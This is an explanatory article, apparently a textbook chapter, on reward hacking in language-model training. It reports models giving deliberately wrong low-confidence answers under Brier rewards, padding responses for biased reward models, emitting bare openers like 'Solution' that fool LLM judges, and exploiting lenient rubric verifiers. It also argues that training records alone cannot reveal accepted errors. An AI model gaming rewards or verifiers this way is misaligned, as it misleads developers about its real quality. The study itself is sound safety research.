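A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so it leaves that confidence unconstrained. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small language models to answer questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100. They used GRPO without its division by the standard deviation. When rewarded only for correctness, one model, Gemma 4 (E2B), answered 39.8% of its questions correctly but stated an average confidence of about 98%.

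One remedy is to reward accurate confidence too, so that the model also classifies its own answers by estimating the probability that each is right. But the model also controls the answers, and it can make them easy to classify by getting them wrong. If wrong answers with very low confidence earn more reward than honest attempts, training makes these wrong answers more common.

Tan and colleagues analyse a family of rewards based on the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Let $c$ be the stated confidence, as a number between 0 and 1. Under the reward they call Brier-$k$, a right answer earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one $g(c)$:

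$$f(c) = 1 - k(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -kc^2$$

A larger $k$ gives accurate confidence more weight relative to the 1 point for a right answer. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$E(c) = p\left[1 - k(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)\,kc^2$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is $2k(p-c)$, so stating the true probability, $c = p$, is always best for an honest attempt. Its value is then

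$$E(p) = p - kp(1-p)$$

which is $p^2$ for Brier-1 and $p(2p-1)$ for Brier-2. With a 40% chance of being right, an honest attempt is worth 0.16 under Brier-1 and −0.08 under Brier-2. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0 under both. Under Brier-2, giving up therefore beats trying whenever $p$ is below one half, whereas under Brier-1 it never does.

For any $k$ above 1, the threshold is $1 - 1/k$. A classifier with two labels would be safe under Brier-2 if it could always choose the likelier label, because its chance of being right would be at least one half. With $k = 3$, the threshold is two thirds, and the same classifier could sometimes gain by writing an invalid label if this counted as an ordinary wrong answer.

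Tan and colleagues also prove which rewards are safe. For smooth functions $f$ and $g$, a reward gives no incentive for this exploit exactly when, for every confidence $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0, \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+)$$

where $0^+$ means a confidence just above zero. The first part ensures that no other confidence earns more than the true one. The second concerns effort. The value of an honest attempt changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$, so a right answer must pay at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest confidence. For Brier-$k$, this difference at zero is $1 - k$, so $k$ can be at most 1.

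A reward for correctness alone also meets these conditions, because both derivatives are zero. If the two fractions are strictly negative at every confidence, as they are for Brier-1, the true probability is the only best choice.

### Where the exploit appeared

The experiments with Qwen 2.5 (3B) used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA, in which the model answers questions from supplied texts. In the modified version, the researchers removed two texts from each question. They removed only irrelevant texts for the easy questions, one relevant text for the medium ones and both relevant texts for the hard ones. The share of correct answers after training was:

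| Questions | Correctness only | Brier-1 | Brier-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath-103K, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
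| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, Brier-2 reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the calculation predicts. By the last training step, the model was answering some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. For one question, it did this in six of its eight answers and guessed in the other two, with confidences of 60 and 70.

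The calculation doesn't explain the total collapse on DeepMath-103K. The model could learn to answer about half of the easy questions there, so it should have kept answering the ones it was likely to get right. Overconfidence early in training may be part of the reason. Under Brier-2, an answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.98 if right and −1.62 if wrong, so a model that always states 0.9 must be right more than 62% of the time to do better than giving up.

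It also doesn't explain why so little happened on BigMath, where the model got only a third of the hard questions right. That average could come from many questions that the model nearly always gets right and many that it nearly always gets wrong, and giving up on the second group would hardly lower accuracy. Training also can't reinforce giving up unless the model sometimes does it. When texts are missing, "Unknown" is a natural reply, which may explain the difference between the two versions of HotpotQA.

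The choice of model also mattered. Qwen 3 (4B) did not develop the exploit on DeepMath-103K under Brier-2. Gemma 4 did on HotpotQA-Modified, but it kept its accuracy under a logarithmic reward, even though giving up should earn a higher reward whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. The theorem shows which rewards create the incentive, but it doesn't predict whether a model will develop the exploit in a particular training run, which Tan and colleagues leave to future work.

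Tan and colleagues count "Unknown" as wrong even when the relevant texts are missing, because the answer keys for their questions never give abstaining as the correct answer. But a medical service might prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 40% chance of being right, and the threshold in Brier-2 would then be a sensible feature. Tan and colleagues show how designers can choose such a threshold, instead of discovering it from a fall in accuracy, by subtracting constants from $f$ and $g$ so that right and wrong answers receive the same reward at the chosen confidence.

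A safe reward can still give a model very little incentive to try. At a 10% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average under Brier-1 and 0.1 under a reward for correctness alone. This may be why Qwen 3, trained on HotpotQA-Modified, declined to answer 25% of the hard questions under Brier-1 but only 6% under the correctness reward. Before this training, the model declined 27%.

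### Predictors that change their own data

The model in these experiments predicted whether its answer was right, and it could improve its predictions by changing the outcome it was predicting. Classifiers that influence people can do something similar. A service that recommends articles and predicts which ones people will click can score better by predicting more accurately, or by changing who its users are and what they like. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own outputs.

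Suppose half of a site's users are easy to predict, with 90% accuracy, and the other half are harder, with 60%. Overall accuracy is 75%. If the recommendations drive most of the second group away, so that they make up only a tenth of users, accuracy rises to 87% even though the predictions for each group have not improved.

Such a shift can also be desirable. A collision warning is meant to make its own prediction false. The news site's designers, however, wanted better predictions about the users they already had, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two ways of raising it.

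Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would raise the score but the learning method wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. Ordinary training on each click as it arrives may hide the incentive to change users, because it adjusts the model only to reduce the current error, not later ones.

One experiment tested whether a learner would accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if its second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient training did not learn to use this. Learners trained by population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best,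 often did. Those that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier targets afterwards, so they scored well and were copied.

In the second test, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Defecting raised its immediate reward by half a point but lowered its reward in the next round by one point. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should have defected. But with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without a population of learners. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, cooperation tended to coincide with the good rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

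Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Each article shown at the top increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, population-based training still caused more change than ordinary training, but only among learners with more than 60% accuracy.

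The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the results don't measure how much real recommenders change their audiences. But they show that a new training method can bring out this behaviour even when the score and the data source stay the same. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its recommender predicts best on live users would be selecting in a similar way.

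Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner made future targets easier, another would benefit. In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, but it did not work well in the simulated recommender.

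## What happens when a classifier's verdict is another model's reward?

The classifiers in the previous experiments received rewards. Developers also use classifiers to reward a second model, called the policy, which they train to produce outputs that the classifier scores highly. The robot that moved its arm until an image classifier classified the result as a success learned this way, and so do many chatbots. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, and a classifier can learn to predict their choice.

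### A classifier of pairs

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score $r$. Its training examples are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label that records which one a person preferred. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, passes the difference between the two scores through the logistic function:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

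Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training uses the same loss as the melanoma classifier. A reward model is therefore an ordinary classifier whose input is a pair of responses.

After this training, developers discard the pairs and use $r$ itself as the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective for the policy $\pi$:

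$$\max_\pi \; E[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so if one response scores $\Delta$ points more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

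### How length enters the score

Suppose raters always choose the better of two answers and don't care about length. The two answers always differ by 100 words, and the better one is longer in 70% of pairs because a thorough answer takes more words. A reward model that could only count words would fit these labels best by adding $w$ points per 100 words, where $1/(1+e^{-w}) = 0.7$, so $w$ is about 0.85. A model that also recognises some of what makes an answer better would give length less weight, but still some, as long as length carries information about quality that the model can't get elsewhere.

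Other cues can affect the reward in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and words repeated from the question. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) adds a confident tone to these cues. He also describes causal reward models, whose scores should stay the same when only such features change.

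Suppose a reward model adds 0.9 points for correcting a factual error and 0.4 points for every 100 words. If the policy's draft contains one error, correcting it earns 0.9 points, while leaving it in and adding 300 words of repetition earns 1.2. The reward model assigns a probability of only 0.57 to the padded answer being better than the corrected one, nearly a tie. But with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the padded answer against the corrected one by $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20.

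The policy could also do both and earn 2.1 points. But it can correct the error only once, and it can keep adding words. Two thousand extra words would earn 8 points, although none of the reward model's training pairs differed by more than 100 words.

### Length bias in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art. For each question in a set of school mathematics problems, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding changed how often all five models picked the correct answer over the wrong one, though it should have made no difference. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at ordinary lengths and much better when the correct answer was padded. Several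 newer models showed the opposite bias, picking the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

We can therefore no longer assume that a reward model favours long answers. But cues other than correctness still affect the score. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", so a policy trained on these scores would be rewarded for sounding certain.

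Correcting for one cue can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of these reward models and subtracted a penalty for each token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the Llama model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. They argue that cues such as length and confidence are correlated, so suppressing one redirects training towards the others. Shorter answers also leave less room for hedging, which may account for some of the overconfidence.

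### True reward rises, then falls

These experiments show that reward models have exploitable errors. Measuring how much harm the errors do as training continues requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

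The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. At twice that distance it is back to zero, so a developer who watched only the proxy could lose the entire gain without noticing. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

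Larger proxies and more comparisons improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger policies did not overoptimize more than smaller ones. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score a policy reached at a given KL distance.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

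$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The true score can fall only if the error is of a different kind, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. The length bonus in the padding example is one such error, because it does little harm at 100 words and a great deal at 2,000.

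The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional preference data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a policy could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, a second gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

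Their theory explains where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ responses, of which only a fraction $p$ are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so the gain $G$ from optimising with a KL divergence of at most $K$ satisfies

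$$G \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't improve the true reward and may reduce it. But in both studies the "true" reward came from another model, so neither measured how human approval changes.

### Judges that accepted "Solution"

When a question has a known answer, developers can use a verifier, which accepts or rejects each output, and reward the outputs it accepts. A program can compare numbers, but free-form answers often need a language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and classifies the response as matching or not. This looks safer than predicting preferences because the judge can compare the response with the correct answer.

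When one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered that their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was accepting openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" as correct answers. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only these openers. Its responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model had surged.

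They then submitted ten empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Six were openers in various languages and the other four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Every acceptance was an accepted error, meaning a wrong output that the verifier passes. They also measured how well many of the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

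| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one question set | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
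| Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 openers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. The agreement test used a model's ordinary answers, so it contained few or no empty ones. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. This may be because the judge had been solving the question itself and comparing its own answer with the reference.

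The last row of the table shows the effect of retraining. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to an existing set of 160,000 judgments. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added sentences, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject.

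Most of the improvement came from the ordinary judgments, though, since training on these alone reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The openers mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The worst case is the more important figure because a policy in training needs only one response that works. The test covers only empty responses, and a judge that rejects them may still accept a wrong solution that looks complete.

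These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on ordinary responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of the points it checked, and GPT-5 4.1%. These rates don't show how often GPT-5 would accept "Solution", because Qwen2.5-72B also looked reliable on ordinary responses.

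### Exploiting a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied rubrics, which developers use when a question has no single correct answer. A rubric lists criteria for a good response to a particular prompt, each with a weight $w_k$. The verifier decides whether each criterion is met ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and when all the weights are positive the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

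The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a three-member panel on 76% to 82% of criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The panel played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

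With the weak verifier, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The verifier's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the share of wrong new credits stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training.

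Even a verifier that is right 92% of the time can produce that remaining share without any exploitation. Suppose it checks 100 criteria, correctly credits 27, wrongly credits 5 and wrongly refuses to credit 3. It is right on 92 of the 100, yet 16% of its credits are wrong. Counting only new credits may raise the figure further, because a verifier that gives inconsistent verdicts on a criterion will sometimes appear to have just begun crediting it. The rise under the weak verifier is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the level under the strong one.

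The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion, for example by giving two items where the rubric asked for three. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the response only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often, without discovering new kinds.

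Some problems remained even with a better verifier. On medical questions, judges with the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, so adding material earned a high reward even when some of it was wrong. The rubric was a poor proxy, as medical cost was for need. HealthBench scores can't show which set of judges was right, because most of the benchmark's criteria also reward responses for including content.

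### A setting where the true reward is known

Panels of models can share blind spots with the verifier they are checking. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this by building a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. Developers can't do this for tasks where no such program exists, and a verifier's records don't show which of the outputs it accepted were wrong.

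In this task, rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can find every smallest set of features sufficient to determine a decision. The policy must explain a decision by citing the features responsible. Its true reward is an F1 score, minus small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision. The F1 score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a smallest sufficient set that the policy cites).

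One of the imperfect verifiers checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a verifier optimistic because, on average, it scores explanations above their true value. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8, but the verifier marks it down as insufficient. An explanation that cites all three plus five irrelevant ones gets the full score, although its precision is 3/8 and its F1 is only 0.55.

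A model with four billion parameters, trained for 150 steps, started with a true score of 0.731. With the exact reward, its true score rose to an average of 0.871 on rules it had not seen. With the optimistic verifier, its true score fell to 0.667 while the verifier's own score reached 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing seven or eight features on average by the end. A second run showed the same pattern, with a final true score of 0.639.

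Another verifier made random mistakes, misjudging 15% of the time whether a feature was cited. These errors did almost as much damage, with true scores of 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs. But the noisy verifier's score ended well below the true score, which would at least prompt a developer to investigate, whereas the optimistic verifier's score was near-perfect.

A language-model judge did no measurable harm in the one run that used it, where the final true score was 0.865, level with the score from exact rewards. This judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, a much narrower task than deciding whether an answer is good.

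The size of the damage is uncertain. On the original set-up, the model scored an average of 0.218 points lower with the optimistic verifier than with exact rewards. In ten runs on a second implementation, the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096 points, and in seven of them it was more than two standard errors from zero. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference between the two implementations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

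### How a rare error becomes a common output

A pneumonia classifier can rely on a hospital's metal markers, but the patients' X-rays don't change to suit it. A policy's outputs do change. Suppose a verifier judges 999 of every 1,000 responses correctly and gives its top score to the remaining one, which is worthless. On a fixed test set, it is 99.9% accurate. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the worthless response wins whenever it appears among the $n$ candidates:

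$$P(\text{error selected}) = 1 - 0.999^n$$

This probability is 63% for $n$ = 1,000 and 99% for $n$ = 5,000. The verifier has not changed, but selection has turned an error that a tester would rarely see into the usual output. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect more gradually, because each accepted error makes similar responses more likely in the next round.

The calculation assumes that the worthless response outscores every honest one. But a verifier that only accepts or rejects gives accepted errors and correct answers the same reward, so the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the original model produced ten correct answers for every accepted error, the ideal trained policy would too. Training would then not make accepted errors more common relative to correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that ended up writing little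 except openers.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trace the discrepancy to the parameters that a real model shares across prompts. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each problem. In some versions each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all the problems had the same one. The verifier's error rate was the same in every version.

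Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked for only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked everywhere, the share averaged 16.0% after training, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With triple the learning rate, the share in this second case rose by an average of 60 percentage points. Each problem where a wrong answer is accepted makes the network more likely to give that answer on the others, and each problem where it is rejected has the opposite effect. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues gave every problem separate parameters.

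Qwen2.5-72B accepted the answer "Solution" for most questions in all five of Zhao and colleagues' sets, which makes it close to a wrong answer that works everywhere. The number of errors a verifier makes is therefore a poor guide to which ones to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors, and the resulting networks differed in true accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points. They recommend starting with the mistakes that the model already repeats across prompts.

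## How can exploitation be detected?

A held-out test can't show whether a classifier learned the intended rule or a shortcut if the two agree on every example in the test. If every cow in a photo collection stands on grass and nothing else does, a classifier that detects grass will score as well as one that detects cows. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) point out in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* that test clips from the same collection as the training clips still contain the shortcut, which inflates the score.

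Most real datasets contain a few examples that contradict the classifier's shortcut, but these have little effect on average accuracy. If 20 of 2,000 test images contradict the shortcut and the classifier gets all 20 wrong, its accuracy drops by one percentage point, which is easy to blame on difficult images.

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* compares the usual tests with tests on outside data, using 13 clinical data sets with 207,487 patients. The usual tests overestimated accuracy by 20% on average. The study attributes this to shortcuts that arise from how hospitals acquire their data. Its estimate of the resulting bias predicted performance on outside data to within 4% on average, which supports the explanation. But patients and labelling practices also differ between hospitals, so shortcuts may not account for the whole gap.

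To detect a shortcut, developers have to establish up to three facts. A cue is available if it predicts the label and a model could extract it from the input. The model uses the cue if changing only the cue changes the output. Using the cue does harm if it causes the classifier to make more mistakes in deployment. Many detection methods establish only that a cue is available.

### Rising reward, falling correctness

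Rewards have a similar weakness, because a verifier pays the same for a correct output as for an accepted error. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for verifiers that accept or reject each output. The following invented figures show how misleading the reward can be:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 40% | 35% |
| Accepted errors | 10% | 45% |
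| Acceptance (the average reward) | 50% | 80% |
| Errors as a share of accepted outputs | 20% | 56% |

A developer who tracks only the reward sees just the third row, which looks like a success. If $p$ is the acceptance rate and $q$ is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, the rate of correct outputs is $p(1-q)$. If $q$ had stayed at 20%, the rise in acceptance would have increased this rate by 24 percentage points, to 64%. But $q$ also rose, which lowered the rate by 29 points, for a net fall of five points.

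Moya and colleagues prove the equivalent for training in very small steps. Correctness falls while the reward rises exactly when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. They also derive when $q$ grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Then $q$ grows exactly when

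$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours errors over correct outputs. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so the more common errors already are, the more it adds to their growth.

In the simplest case, with one prompt, one correct output, one error and a separate parameter for each output, $q$ grows only if the error is already more common than the correct output. An error that started at 10% would therefore become less common relative to a correct output that started at 40%. The increase in the table therefore requires errors and correct outputs to share parameters, as they did in Li and colleagues' multiplication problems. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of a simple policy, correctness improved when $q$ started at 10%, rose and then fell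 when $q$ started at 30%, and fell throughout when $q$ started at 50%.

### What the training record can't show

A developer might hope to find the errors by monitoring the training run more closely. Moya and colleagues consider a hypothetical monitor with access to everything the run produces, including prompts, outputs, verdicts, parameters and gradients. They compare a world in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some are wrong.

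The two runs start with the same parameters and the same random choices, so they draw the same prompt and the policy produces the same output. The verifier then returns the same verdict and the policy makes the same update, so the next step is identical too. By induction, the whole record is identical. Any monitor that raises an alarm in one world also raises it in the other, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. A record in which acceptance climbs from 50% to 80% fits the table above and a policy whose correct outputs rose from 50% to 80% equally well.

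Knowing that errors exist isn't enough to find them. For any accepted output, some assignment of right and wrong answers fits the record and makes the monitor mislabel that output at least half the time. A correction based only on the record also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs, because the accepted errors and the correct outputs could swap places without changing the record. This limit applies to penalties for drifting from the starting model, because they use only the policy and the verifier.

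The proofs assume that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, and that the verdicts are the only evidence of correctness in the record. They also assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, but dropping this assumption only adds possible assignments, so the limits still hold.

However, the proofs rule out only a guarantee that covers every conceivable assignment. They don't show that monitors fail on every task, because knowledge of the task can rule out many assignments. In the record of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, which was a clear warning. The researchers could interpret it because they knew from outside the record that "Solution" doesn't answer a mathematics question.

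### What audits add

An audit shows whether a chosen output is really correct, so it rules out every assignment that disagrees with the result. In the example above, a developer who audited 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs at each stage would find about 20 errors before training and 56 after, with a standard error of four or five. Rarer errors take more audits to find. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, a developer needs about 300 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. These figures hold only if the outputs are chosen at random, because a developer who checked only suspicious outputs would miss errors that look convincing.

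Audits can also guide training. Moya and colleagues calculate the parameter change that would make audited errors less likely, then remove the part that would alter the acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct output, the remaining change can only move probability from errors to correct outputs.

They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. After ordinary training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted output and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

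The task made both the exploit and the audits easy. The researchers had planted the hint and trained the model beforehand on a mixture that included 30% accepted errors, and a program could check every digit. Auditing a medical answer might take a specialist an hour, and the audit could still be wrong. The theoretical guarantee also requires audits to cover all the errors the policy makes, although the experiment shows that partial coverage can work. With very few audits, the estimated correction becomes noisy and may point in the wrong direction.

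### Screening the data before training

Developers can look for available cues before they train a classifier. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, screen medical images for attributes such as the clinic or the presence of a ruler, and measure two properties of each. An attribute's utility is how much knowing it reduces uncertainty about the label. For attribute $A$ and label $Y$, this is the mutual information

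$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss.

An attribute is detectable if a network can predict it from the image. To test this, the researchers typically divide the images into three parts, train a network on two of them to predict the attribute, and record its predictions $\hat A$ for the third. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, then calculate the conditional mutual information $CMI(\hat A; A \mid Y)$, which measures how much information the predictions carry about the attribute among images with the same label. They compare the result with shuffled data to check whether it could be due to chance.

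One of their experiments shows why they compare only images with the same label. They invented an attribute that left no trace in the images but correlated with whether a lesion was malignant. Networks predicted this attribute well above chance, because they could recognise malignancy and guess the attribute from that. Once the researchers controlled for the label, the attribute no longer appeared detectable.

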